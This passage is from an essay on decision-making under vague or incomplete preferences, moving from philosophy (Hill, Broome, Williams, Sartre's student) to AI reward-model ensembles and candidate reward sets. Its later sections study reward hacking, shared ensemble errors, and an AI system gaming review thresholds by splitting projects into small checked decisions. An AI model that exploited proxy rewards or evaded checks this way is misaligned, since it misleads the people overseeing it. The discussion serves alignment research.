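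*Confidence in preferences* (Hill 2012) applies the same idea to values. A person may be confident that they would sacrifice one life to save a thousand, less confident that they would do so to save ten, and quite unsure about choosing between a gifted musician and a talented economist. The sets contain complete rankings of the options instead of probability functions. If the rankings in the relevant set disagree, the person defers the choice. For the careers, we could use three ranges of weights.

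| Importance of the decision | Range of weights | C(8) and S | C(10) and S | C(14) and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.48 to 0.52 | C(8) better | C(10) better | C(14) better |
| medium | 0.4 to 0.6 | defer | C(10) better | C(14) better |
| high | 0.3 to 0.7 | defer | defer | C(14) better |

Someone choosing a summer job might use the first range, and someone choosing a lifelong career might use the last. The rule at each level is unanimity, so it avoids the problems of quota rules. In the terms of List and colleagues, the rule requires unanimity over part of the list of sharpenings, and the importance of the decision determines which part.

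Hill's sets require less precision than Lyon's curve. We need only say which rankings are more plausible than others, without assigning numbers to them. This is still quite demanding, because we have to compare every ranking with every other. We would have to say, for example, whether a weight of 0.41 is more plausible than one of 0.58.

A sharp line also remains in the choice of range. With only three ranges, a slight rise in the stakes can turn a choice into a deferral. We could use many ranges that differ only slightly, so that each small rise in the stakes affects only a few comparisons. Each comparison would still have an exact level of stakes at which the person should start to defer. But for Hill this level depends partly on how cautious the person is, and two people with the same confidence in their values may differ in caution. Nobody has to discover the level from the meaning of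 "better", so it is easier to accept that a person chooses it.

The sets describe how confident a person is, but this does not settle whether C(9.7) is definitely better than S. To answer that question, a supervaluationist still needs to know which weights are admissible. If the largest range includes every weight between 0 and 1, little more than dominance is left to guide the most important decisions. To avoid this, the person has to exclude some extreme weights, and exactly where they set the cutoff affects those decisions.

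## Choosing by unanimous agreement when membership of the set is vague

Hill's rule requires agreement across a set of rankings. Economists have a general reason to take such rules seriously, because a set of utility functions can exactly represent a person's preferences when they are orderly but leave some pairs of options unranked. But an exact set has an exact boundary, and any choice rule that uses the set may depend on where that boundary lies.

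### Preferences that leave some pairs unranked

In this theory, a lottery is a prospect that gives each of several prizes with a known probability, such as an even chance of the adventurous career, S, or the secure career C(7). A utility function assigns a number to each prize. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities. The standard theory of expected utility has four main axioms:

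- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person considers at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- *Independence*: p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with a third lottery is at least as good as the same mixture of q with that lottery.
- *Continuity*: if every lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the lotteries that the two sequences approach.

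A person who satisfies all four ranks lotteries by the expected utility of a single function. Someone who cannot rank S against C(7) violates completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved what remains when we drop that axiom and keep the others. There is then a set of utility functions, U, such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U,

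where E(u, p) is the expected utility of p on the function u. If the functions disagree, the person has no preference either way.

Their theorem applies when the prizes form a compact metric space, for example all salaries from 0 to 100 inclusive. They left open whether it also holds for lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from an arbitrary collection. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) proved that it does if the collection is finite or countably infinite, and that it can fail if the collection is any larger.

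We can multiply any function in the set U by a positive number, or add a constant to it, without changing the preferences that U represents. We can also add to U any averages or limits of functions already in it. Leonetti shows that any two sets that represent the same preferences become identical once we add everything that these operations produce.

In the careers example, the function with a weight of 0.5 on income is the average of those with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The two endpoints therefore represent the same preferences as the whole range between them. But no average of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.39. If we add 0.39, the person no longer considers C(9.7) at least as good as S.

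This is why a precise preference relation determines a precise set. A function belongs to the largest set that represents the preferences if and only if it never contradicts one of them. If it is definite which preferences hold, it is also definite which functions belong to the set. Weaker axioms do not avoid this. Leonetti also drops transitivity and continuity and obtains a family of sets instead of a single set, but the family is unique in a similar way.

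The theorem assumes a precise relation, so it does not show that anyone's preferences are this precise. If it is unclear whether a person prefers C(9.7) to S, a supervaluationist can apply the theorem separately to each way of sharpening "prefers". Each sharpening gives its own range of weights, so we again have a set of ranges, like those in Fine's and Rabinowicz's models.

### Three rules for choosing

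The set describes what a person prefers, but it does not determine what they should do when the functions disagree. Three common rules are:

- *The improvement rule*: keep the present arrangement unless an alternative is better on every function.
- *The avoidance rule*: do not choose an option if some single alternative is better on every function.
- *The worst-case rule*: find each option's lowest score on any function in the set, and choose the option whose lowest score is highest.

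Suppose a person already has career S and is offered C(7). The improvement rule requires them to stay, because S is better at weights below 0.5. The avoidance rule allows them to stay or move. The worst-case rule requires them to move, because C(7) never scores below 4.6, while S scores only 4.4 at a weight of 0.6.

The next table gives the income scores at which the advice changes if the range ends at 0.6 but begins at different weights.

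| Lowest weight in the set | C(t) is better than S on every weight when t exceeds | C(t) has the better worst case when t exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.38 | 10.2 | 6.7 |

The improvement rule and the avoidance rule both depend on the middle column, but adding functions to the set can only make the improvement rule stricter and the avoidance rule more lenient. For C(9.2), if the weights begin at 0.42, the improvement rule lets the person leave S and the avoidance rule requires it. If they begin at 0.40, the improvement rule forbids the move and the avoidance rule permits either career. Including doubtful functions "to be safe" is therefore cautious only under the improvement rule.

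The worst-case rule seems less sensitive to the boundary, but it requires a way to compare scores on different functions, which the preferences do not supply. Suppose that, for each weight, we subtract S's score from the score of every career. This adds a constant to each function, so the preferences stay the same. S now scores 0 at every weight, and C(7) scores −1 at a weight of 0.4, so the person should stay under the worst-case rule. With these scores, the person should move only if t is above 9.5, the same threshold as under the improvement rule.

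### Why a maximiser ends up at the boundary

Few randomly chosen options would fall where the boundary matters, but someone who wants as much as a rule allows will look for the ones that do.

Suppose a town will approve a developer's road if it leaves the town no worse off on any admissible weight. The road brings 30 units of faster travel and uses x units of parkland. If w is the weight on travel, the gain is 30w and the loss is x(1 − w), so the plan passes when

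x ≤ 30w/(1 − w).

The limit is 20 units at a weight of 0.4 and rises with the weight, so if the range begins at 0.4, a plan that uses 20 units passes at every weight in the range. The limit falls to 18.4 if the range begins at 0.38 and rises to 21.7 if it begins at 0.42.

The developer profits from the land and wants as much of it as possible. A developer who believes that the range begins at 0.4 will ask for exactly 20 units. But if it is unclear where between 0.38 and 0.42 the range begins, it is also unclear whether this plan is acceptable. If plans used random amounts of land between 0 and 40 units, only about one in twelve would fall between 18.4 and 21.7, but the developer's plan falls there because it aims for the limit.

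This happens whenever a constraint is binding, meaning that the maximiser could do better without it. If the chosen plan passed on every function with something to spare, the developer could take slightly more land and still pass, so the chosen plan would not be the developer's best option. At the best option, the town must therefore only just break even on at least one function. In this example, that is the function with the lowest weight, which is also the one whose membership of the set is in doubt. The maximiser could equally be a government department with a budget to spend or a trained AI system.

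The argument depends on the developer being able to adjust the plan in small steps. If parkland came only in blocks of 8 units, the developer would take 16. That amount passes on every weight above about 0.35, so the doubt about 0.38 and 0.42 would not matter.

The town could also set a limit well inside the clear cases, such as 15 units. The developer would take exactly 15, but the plan would still pass at every weight of one third or more. A sharp limit does no harm here, because the town has chosen it. However, the town would have to refuse a plan that needs 17 units, even though it would be an improvement on every weight in dispute.

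The worst-case rule sometimes gives the same recommendation even when the boundary of the admissible range is vague. Suppose a person can design a career by dividing ten points between income and adventure. An equal division scores 5 at every weight. An unequal division scores 5 at a weight of 0.5 but less than 5 on one side of it. The worst-case rule therefore recommends an equal division, whether the range begins at 0.38, 0.40 or 0.42. The choice would change only if the range no longer included weights on both sides of 0.5.

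### What evidence can cure

Besides being uncertain about where the range begins, a candidate set may leave out the right function. If the correct weight on travel is 0.35, the developer's plan loses the town 13 units of value and gains it only 10.5, although the plan passes on every weight from 0.4 up. The same kind of error occurs if every function in the set ignores something important, such as noise.

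A different problem arises when the set contains the right function but we don't know which one it is. If the correct weight is 0.5, a plan that uses 25 units of parkland is a clear improvement, but the town will reject it because it fails at 0.4. By requiring unanimity, the town avoids plans that are worse under the correct weight, but it also rejects some good ones.

When the boundary of the admissible set is vague, there may be no fact about whether a weight of 0.39 is admissible, and therefore no fact about whether a plan that uses 19.5 units passes the unanimity test.

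When the correct weight is unknown but depends on what the residents want, the town can ask them and remove the weights that do not fit their answers. Evidence can also reveal that a function is missing from the set, for example if residents object to a road that every function ranks as an improvement. But the town won't discover the missing function if it uses evidence only to choose among the functions it already has.

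Evidence does not resolve vagueness. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, compares two people who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. One has forgotten what was said and could ask the other guests. The other remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous and the speaker was rather drunk, so it is a borderline case of a promise. The second person has nothing left to find out. Epistemicists would reply that there is a fact about whether this was a promise, but they also think no evidence could reveal it.

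When evidence cannot settle a vague boundary, people can settle it by decision. The town, for example, could declare that the weights begin at 0.4. But the declared range could still be too narrow and leave out the right function.

### Sartre's student

Broome tests his account of vagueness on a choice that Jean-Paul Sartre described. During the German occupation of France, a student must decide whether to stay with his mother, who badly needs him, or leave for Britain to join the Free French Forces. Andersson and Herlitz point out that further study or expert advice will not tell him which is better.

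In Broome's version, the student chooses twice. On the first day he can leave by a fairly safe route, and he decides to stay. The next day only a more dangerous route remains, and he decides to leave. Staying is incommensurate with leaving by either route, so neither choice looks wrong by itself. Yet he takes the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one, which is definitely better.

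Broome assumes that it is permissible to choose one of two options if and only if the other is not better. If the incommensurateness is hard, then definitely neither option is better on either day, so both choices are definitely permissible. Broome considers several ways to explain what went wrong and finds them weak. The student's intention to stay would normally persist, but he may reconsider it. He might give himself a new reason to stay by committing himself to his mother, as Chang suggests, but he might also decide without doing so. Rabinowicz would object that the student's preferences are circular. But one of the main arguments against circular preferences is that they lead to outcomes like this one, so that argument cannot explain why the outcome involves a mistake.

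If the incommensurateness is soft, then, as in Chang's example of banking and interior design, at least one of the two choices was impermissible on every sharpening. So the student definitely did something impermissible, although neither choice was definitely impermissible.

The careers example gives the same result. Suppose a person chooses S over C(8), and then C(7) over S. Only the second choice is wrong on weights up to about 0.45, both are wrong between there and 0.5, and only the first is wrong from 0.5 up. At least one choice is wrong wherever the admissible range begins or ends, because C(8) is better than C(7) on every weight above zero.

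Vagueness also allows degrees of permissibility. The better the route to Britain, the less permissible it is to stay. If the safe route was nearly good enough to be definitely better than staying, most of the fault lies in the student's first choice.

Elson has argued that this first choice restricts what the student may do on the second day, because he ought to avoid the combination of staying on the first day and leaving on the second. Since he can no longer change the first choice, he ought not to leave. Broome replies with a case in which both routes are definitely better than staying. A student there who wrongly stayed on the first day should certainly leave on the second, to correct the mistake as well as he can. So a requirement to avoid the combination may no longer apply after the first choice. In the original case, Broome thinks the student may come to regret staying and may permissibly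 leave.

### Acting on one sharpening at a time

Robert Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, reaches a different conclusion about repeated choices. His main example is a selfish man called Alpha, who is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, but the machine changes people so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that will make Omega rich if Alpha gives up a little money now, which he would otherwise spend on a party. In a later variation, the broker also offers a small bonus if Alpha lets a coin decide. The utilities for Alpha are as follows:

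| Choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |
| Let a coin decide | 56 | −94 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and refusing would have −40, so he should invest. Williams denies that we can calculate expected utility this way when there is no fact about whether Omega is Alpha. He proposes instead a rule called Caprice, which lets Alpha choose any option that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or refuse.

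Caprice forbids the coin because it is not the best option on either sharpening. The avoidance rule would allow it, since neither investing nor refusing is better than the coin on both sharpenings. So Caprice is the stricter rule, and it forbids any compromise that is second best on every sharpening.

Williams adds another rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, giving each option a probability that matches the share of sharpenings on which it is best. This differs from tossing a coin because Alpha makes the choice himself and then has to stand by it.

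Alpha has to stand by his choice because otherwise he could lose money for nothing. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the deal. Cancelling is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice seems to allow it. But investing and then cancelling gives Alpha 5 or −95, which is worse on both sharpenings than refusing at the start. Williams therefore removes from the set, after each choice, every sharpening on which that choice was not permissible. Once Alpha has invested, only the sharpening on which he is Omega remains, so he must not cancel.

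By the same reasoning, Sartre's student may not leave on the second day. Once he has stayed on the first day, the only sharpenings left are those on which staying was at least as good as leaving safely, and on all of these staying is better than leaving dangerously. Williams's rule therefore excludes the bad outcome, which Broome's account does not. But it also makes the student's obligations on the second day depend on a choice he may have made at random on the first, and under the rule he cannot treat that choice as a mistake.

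Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, extends the approach to conflicts of value, following Broome's view that they are cases of indeterminacy. In the later paper with the example of the promise, Williams says that any act that is not definitely wrong is permissible. If it is indefinite whether an act is wrong, a neutral critic could not condemn it, because condemning it requires taking a side on a question that has no definite answer.

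This rule seems too lenient in some cases. Suppose I have promised someone a blue object and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Bringing the fork is not definitely wrong, but I should obviously bring the spoon. Williams agrees, holding that both acts are permissible but that a good person will avoid relying on an arbitrary judgement when a reliable way of doing the right thing is available.

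### When it is vague what is definitely permissible

In the choice between S and C(9.2), choosing S is definitely wrong if the admissible weights begin at 0.42, but if they begin at 0.40, it is indefinite whether choosing S is wrong. Williams's rule permits whatever is not definitely wrong, so it is vague whether the rule permits S.

Williams notes that higher-order vagueness can produce new borderline cases for theories that try to keep indeterminacy out of decisions about what to do, and this applies to his own rule too. He could forbid only what is *definitely* definitely wrong. His argument about neutral critics would support this, because someone who condemns the choice of S now has to take a side on where the admissible weights begin. But each added "definitely" makes the rule permit more, and in the fixed-margin model, a rule with five of them forbids little more than choosing dominated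 options.

His advice about the spoon works better. Choosing C(9.2) is not definitely wrong, wherever the weights begin, so a person who wants to be sure of acting permissibly can choose it. More generally, a person can pick a weight that clearly belongs to the set, such as 0.5, and choose whatever is best on it. Both Caprice and the avoidance rule permit that option however we settle the doubtful cases, because it is best on at least one admissible weight.

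The method helps people who only want to act permissibly. It does not help someone who has to decide whether another person's choice of S was wrong, or a developer who wants to take as much land as possible. It also does not help with the improvement rule, which requires an option to be better under every weight, including the doubtful ones.

Broome's degrees of permissibility also let us say that choosing S over C(9.2) is less permissible than choosing S over C(9), without knowing exactly where the weights begin. Randomize is similarly gradual. If the weights are evenly spread, the chance of choosing S over C(9.2) is 14% when they begin at 0.38, 5% when they begin at 0.40, and zero when they begin at 0.42. Neither approach settles the point at which choosing S becomes definitely wrong.

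That point matters more when choices are repeated. Suppose a person chooses S over C(9.2) and is then offered C(9.1). If the weights begin at 0.40, Williams's updating rule leaves only those up to about 0.41. S is better than C(9.1) on all of these, so the person must keep S. If the weights begin at 0.42, the first choice was wrong on every weight. The rule covers only choices that are permissible on some sharpenings, so presumably all the weights remain. C(9.1) is better than S on every one of them, so the person must take it. A small difference in where the weights begin therefore reverses the advice. On Broome's view, taking C(9.1) is required if the weights begin at 0.42 and not definitely wrong if they begin at 0.40, so the person can take it without settling where they begin.

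## AI systems trained or steered by a set of candidate reward functions

A person choosing a career can pick a weight that clearly belongs to the admissible set and leave the set's boundary vague, but a computer program that checks a whole set of functions for agreement needs an exact list of them or an exact rule for membership. Researchers have designed several kinds of AI objective around such sets and have drawn the boundary in different ways.

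Most of these designs use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward function scores the results. Training adjusts the system's policy, or way of choosing actions, to raise the score. Developers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they train on a proxy, a reward function that approximates the true one. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward function. Using a set of candidate functions offers some protection against this, because behaviour that exploits a flaw in one function may score badly on another.

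### Where the sets come from

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not maximise a single utility function. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies certain attractive principles about wellbeing, because together they require a cycle in which each population is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Eckersley suggests leaving some pairs unranked, and gives Broome's theory of a vague neutral level of wellbeing as a plausible example.

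Leaving one pair unranked is never enough to remove a cycle, because the cycle's other comparisons would rank that pair by transitivity. Another option is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. In a cycle of n principles, every complete ranking violates at least one, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has a probability of violation of 1/n or more. Neither result determines which moral views an objective should include. If developers count an outcome as better only when every view on a list agrees, their choice of list sets the boundary of the admissible ways of making "better" precise.

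Sometimes nobody has to write the list of candidate reward functions. *Why Not Subagents?* restates and then revises an argument from John Wentworth's earlier essay *Why Subagents?*. According to that argument, if a system has incomplete preferences but nobody can exploit it, we can view it as a committee of utility maximisers. The system's preferences then determine the committee's members, much as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues. If it is unclear what the system prefers, it is therefore also unclear which members the committee has.

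For language models, the set is usually an ensemble of reward models, neural networks trained on examples of which of two answers people prefer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The set's boundary depends on how many models the developers train and what they vary between them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards. Developers then have to choose the distribution, which raises the same difficulty as Lyon's curves.

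*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines the candidate set as every reward function within a chosen angle of a proxy reward function. It treats each function as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every action in every situation, and measures the angle after discarding differences that no policy can affect. Two functions at an angle of zero rank all policies alike.

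Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under a base policy, such as one modelled on ordinary human driving. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together in normal traffic. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use this definition to build a candidate set of every reward function that has a chosen correlation, r, with the proxy. They then train a policy to do as well as possible on the worst-case function in the set.

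### Errors that every model shares

Coste and colleagues tested their ensembles against a much larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement. They mislabelled a quarter of the training examples to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each request and kept the one that the ensemble scored highest. The quality of the chosen answers was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. As the number of answers grew, quality eventually fell with the average but never with the lowest-score and penalty rules.

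This success depends on the models making different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the seeds for both pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, and the later stage. The resulting models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles with varied pretraining also worked better than those that varied only the later stage.

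Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Summaries became too short when Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy and too long when they trained for quality, and an assistant overused formulaic answers. Training led to these outputs because all the models in the ensemble shared the same weaknesses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the models in an ensemble share a bias, training converges on the policy that suits their biased average.

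Shared errors are also hard to detect. If every model overrates long answers by two points, the scores are exactly what accurate models would give if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a shared error therefore cannot be detected from the models' scores and disagreements without outside evidence or further assumptions. They also derive a limit on how far the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality on average. The limit rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so it more than doubles between 2 answers and 32.

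Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible panels from five scoring models and used them to choose among answers to mathematics problems. Panels of five chose a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. Averaging all five scores led to a correct choice on 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. Using the lowest score instead of the average made no clear difference. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and this was the only task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

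Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of language models gains from adding members. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Five were equivalent to almost 2, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed on an answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

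No system was being trained to score well with Kohli's panel, so the agreement was measured without any pressure to exploit it. The result still shows that the number of models in a set is a poor guide to how much the set covers, so a unanimity rule over nine models may be little stricter than one over five.

### What happened when researchers moved the boundary

Karwowski and colleagues use their angle to decide when to stop training. Suppose the next change in behaviour points 70° away from the proxy. Every function within 15° of the proxy is at most 85° from the direction of change, so the change improves the policy on all of them. But if the set extends to 25° from the proxy, some of its functions are 95° from the direction of change, and the change makes the policy worse on those. Training therefore has to stop once the change's angle from the proxy and the set's maximum angle from the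 proxy add up to more than 90°.

In small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without early stopping. Stopping early always prevented the fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee holds as long as the chosen angle is large enough to include the true reward, but training may stop too soon if the angle is larger than necessary.

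A function at the edge of the set determines the stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues note that if training continued past that point, almost always exactly one function in the set would fall, while most of the others would rise. They also describe training as a path of straight stretches joined at corners. If one stretch lies 70° from the proxy, a limit of 19° allows all of it and a limit of 21° allows none. A small change in the limit can therefore move the stopping point a long way or not at all.

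Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of r in each of four simulated tasks: watering tomatoes, managing traffic, responding to a pandemic and controlling blood glucose. The table gives the average true reward at each value, and higher numbers are better. The first row shows the base policy.

| Assumed correlation, r | Tomatoes | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
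| base policy | 5.96 | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.79 | −1,313 | −16.31 | −150.2 |
| 0.3 | 7.68 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 |
| 0.4 | 8.24 | −733 | −19.21 | −113.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.38 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 |
| 0.6 | 6.65 | −1,323 | −13.15 | −95.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | −1,359 | −11.20 | −33.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 |

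No single value of r beat the base policy on all four tasks. Beating it required an r of 0.3 or 0.4 on the traffic task, and 0.7 or more on the pandemic and glucose tasks. On the tomato task, raising r from 0.6 to 0.7 reduced the reward from 6.65 to 0.16. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, and results varied little between seeds, so these jumps are probably not due to chance.

Imperfect training may explain some of these results. The base policy's worst case is zero on Liu and colleagues' scale, so the best policy for any r should score at least zero. Every policy in the table had an estimated worst case below zero, which suggests that training did not find the best ones. The sets are also not nested. Each contains only functions whose correlation is exactly r, so lowering r replaces the old set with one that allows more extreme functions.

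Perfect training could still produce jumps. Let P be how much more proxy reward a policy earns than the base policy, in standard deviations. Let D measure how far its behaviour departs from the base policy's, beyond what the extra proxy reward accounts for. Liu and colleagues' formula for the worst case is then

rP − √(1 − r²) × D.

Suppose a bold policy has P = 4 and D = 2.5, and a cautious one has P = 1 and D = 0.5. At r = 0.5, the bold policy scores −0.17 and the cautious one 0.07. At r = 0.6, the bold policy scores 0.40 and the cautious one 0.20. Each score changes smoothly with r, but the best choice switches from the cautious policy to the bold one at about r = 0.55.

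Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose r. They suggest starting with a moderate value or estimating r from a sample of situations where the true reward is known. They also propose looking for a policy that comes as close as possible to the best one at every value of r.

### What vagueness adds to ordinary misspecification

All these experiments have a definite standard of success, such as the larger model's score, the simulator's true reward or the majority view of 100 people. Failures therefore occur because the set leaves out the right function or because nobody knows which function is right. The experiments provide no direct evidence about vague boundaries, so the points that follow are inferences from the philosophy.

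Suppose a government cares about preventing infections, with weight w, and about keeping schools and businesses open, with weight 1 − w. The proxy counts only infections. If the two goals vary independently and by the same amount under the base policy, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is

w/√(w² + (1 − w)²).

If the lowest admissible weight is between 0.38 and 0.42, the lowest admissible correlation is between 0.52 and 0.59. The switch from the cautious policy to the bold one falls inside this range, so it is unclear which policy has the better worst case.

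If the government had an exact weight in mind that the developers did not know, the developers could estimate r from a sample, as Liu and colleagues suggest. But they could not use a sample to find where the admissible weights begin, because officials would have to choose a weight before they could supply the true rewards.

Vagueness can also look like noise in the training data. Coste and colleagues report that human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, and they simulate this disagreement by flipping labels at random. But some real disagreement may concern borderline cases, where neither label is a mistake. Eckersley makes a related point about people who decline to say which of two outcomes is better. Existing systems treat this as ignorance or as a judgment that the two are about equally good, but the person may be torn between goals that cannot be traded off.

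Vagueness probably does not explain most of the shared errors, though. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but differences in difficulty, measured by that disagreement, accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in the main test. A slightly different boundary is unlikely to help when nine models agree on a wrong answer. For current systems, shared errors and missing functions seem to be a larger problem than vagueness. Once developers have dealt with those problems, vagueness limits how far better data can improve the set.

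### Is a stipulated line harmless?

Since a program needs some line, we might treat it like a legal voting age. The law needs a rule, and 18 is one of several reasonable choices, even though nobody thinks people become mature on that birthday. The rule does little harm because people just under 18 are much like people just over it, and nobody can change their age to qualify.

Optimisation removes the second safeguard because a maximiser ends up at the line, as in the example of the developer's road. This alone need not do much harm. If the town stipulates that the weights begin at 0.4, the developer takes 20 units of parkland. If the weight should have been 0.38, the town gains 11.4 units of value from the plan and loses 12.4, a net loss of only 1 unit. If the weight should have been 0.42, the town has a net gain of 1 unit.

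Repetition makes the error more serious. Every plan uses the line in the same way, so if 0.38 is right, a hundred such plans lose the town 100 units. Mistakes may offset each other when cases fall on either side of a line by chance, but these mistakes all go in the same direction. The same holds for an AI system that makes thousands of similar decisions under one stipulated boundary.

The first safeguard can fail too. Weights of 0.38 and 0.40 give similar verdicts about every plan of moderate size, but two reward functions with almost the same correlation to a proxy may be very different. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition covers only situations that arise under the base policy, and rewards can differ without limit elsewhere. Functions with correlations of 0.59 and 0.60 may therefore assign very different rewards to an unfamiliar action, so closeness to the line offers no protection if training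 leads the system to take that action.

A stipulated line between admissible and inadmissible reward functions is safest when the functions just outside it nearly agree with those just inside about everything the system might do, and when a small shift in the line changes the system's behaviour only slightly. Developers can check the effect of a shift by moving the line, but it is harder to establish that the functions nearly agree when the system may do things nobody anticipated.

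### Designing for an unclear boundary

The simplest response is a safety margin. Developers who think the true reward is within 20° of the proxy could use 30°. Karwowski and colleagues' guarantee would still hold, though some reward would be lost. Developers who use correlations could similarly assume a lower r than seems likely, but Liu and colleagues' policies for an r of 0.1 were worse than the base policy on every task. A margin that is safe in theory can do harm if training cannot find a good policy for the more demanding objective.

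Developers could also use wider sets for more important decisions, as in Hill's theory. This requires nested sets, which they could obtain by including every correlation above a minimum instead of one exact value. Someone has to judge how important each decision is. If the system does this, training may favour policies that divide a large project into many small decisions, each checked against a narrow set. People should therefore set the level of importance for the project as a whole.

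The system could also ask people about cases near the line. Eckersley describes a rule under which a system takes the action most likely to be best only if its probability of being best exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the system would act if the probabilities were 65% and 30% but ask if they were 55% and 40%. The margin is another sharp line, but misplacing it usually leads only to an unnecessary question or a missed one in a close case.

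Eckersley warns that people often overlook important ethical principles and can make a series of choices with bad results. Optimisation also affects which cases people review. Suppose the town's officials must review any plan that uses between 18.4 and 21.7 units of parkland, the range that depends on where the weights begin. A developer who wants to avoid the delay will ask for just under 18.4 units. That plan passes on every disputed weight, so the rule works as a safety margin even if the officials never review anything.

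A system that asks for help only when its reward models disagree will miss the errors they all share. In Kohli's test, about 9% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and such a system would not have asked about any of them. People therefore need to check some cases where the models agree, preferably using evidence that does not come from similar models.

Finally, developers can train or test a system with several boundaries and report how its behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues' table shows why this is useful, since results for the traffic task at 0.3 and 0.4 alone would have made the method look reliable. Outside a simulation, developers usually cannot measure the true reward, but they can still compare what the policies do. If the policies behave alike throughout the doubtful range, the exact boundary within it matters little. If they differ, as the bold and cautious policies do between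 0.52 and 0.59, the people responsible can see from the report that choosing a boundary also means choosing between those policies.
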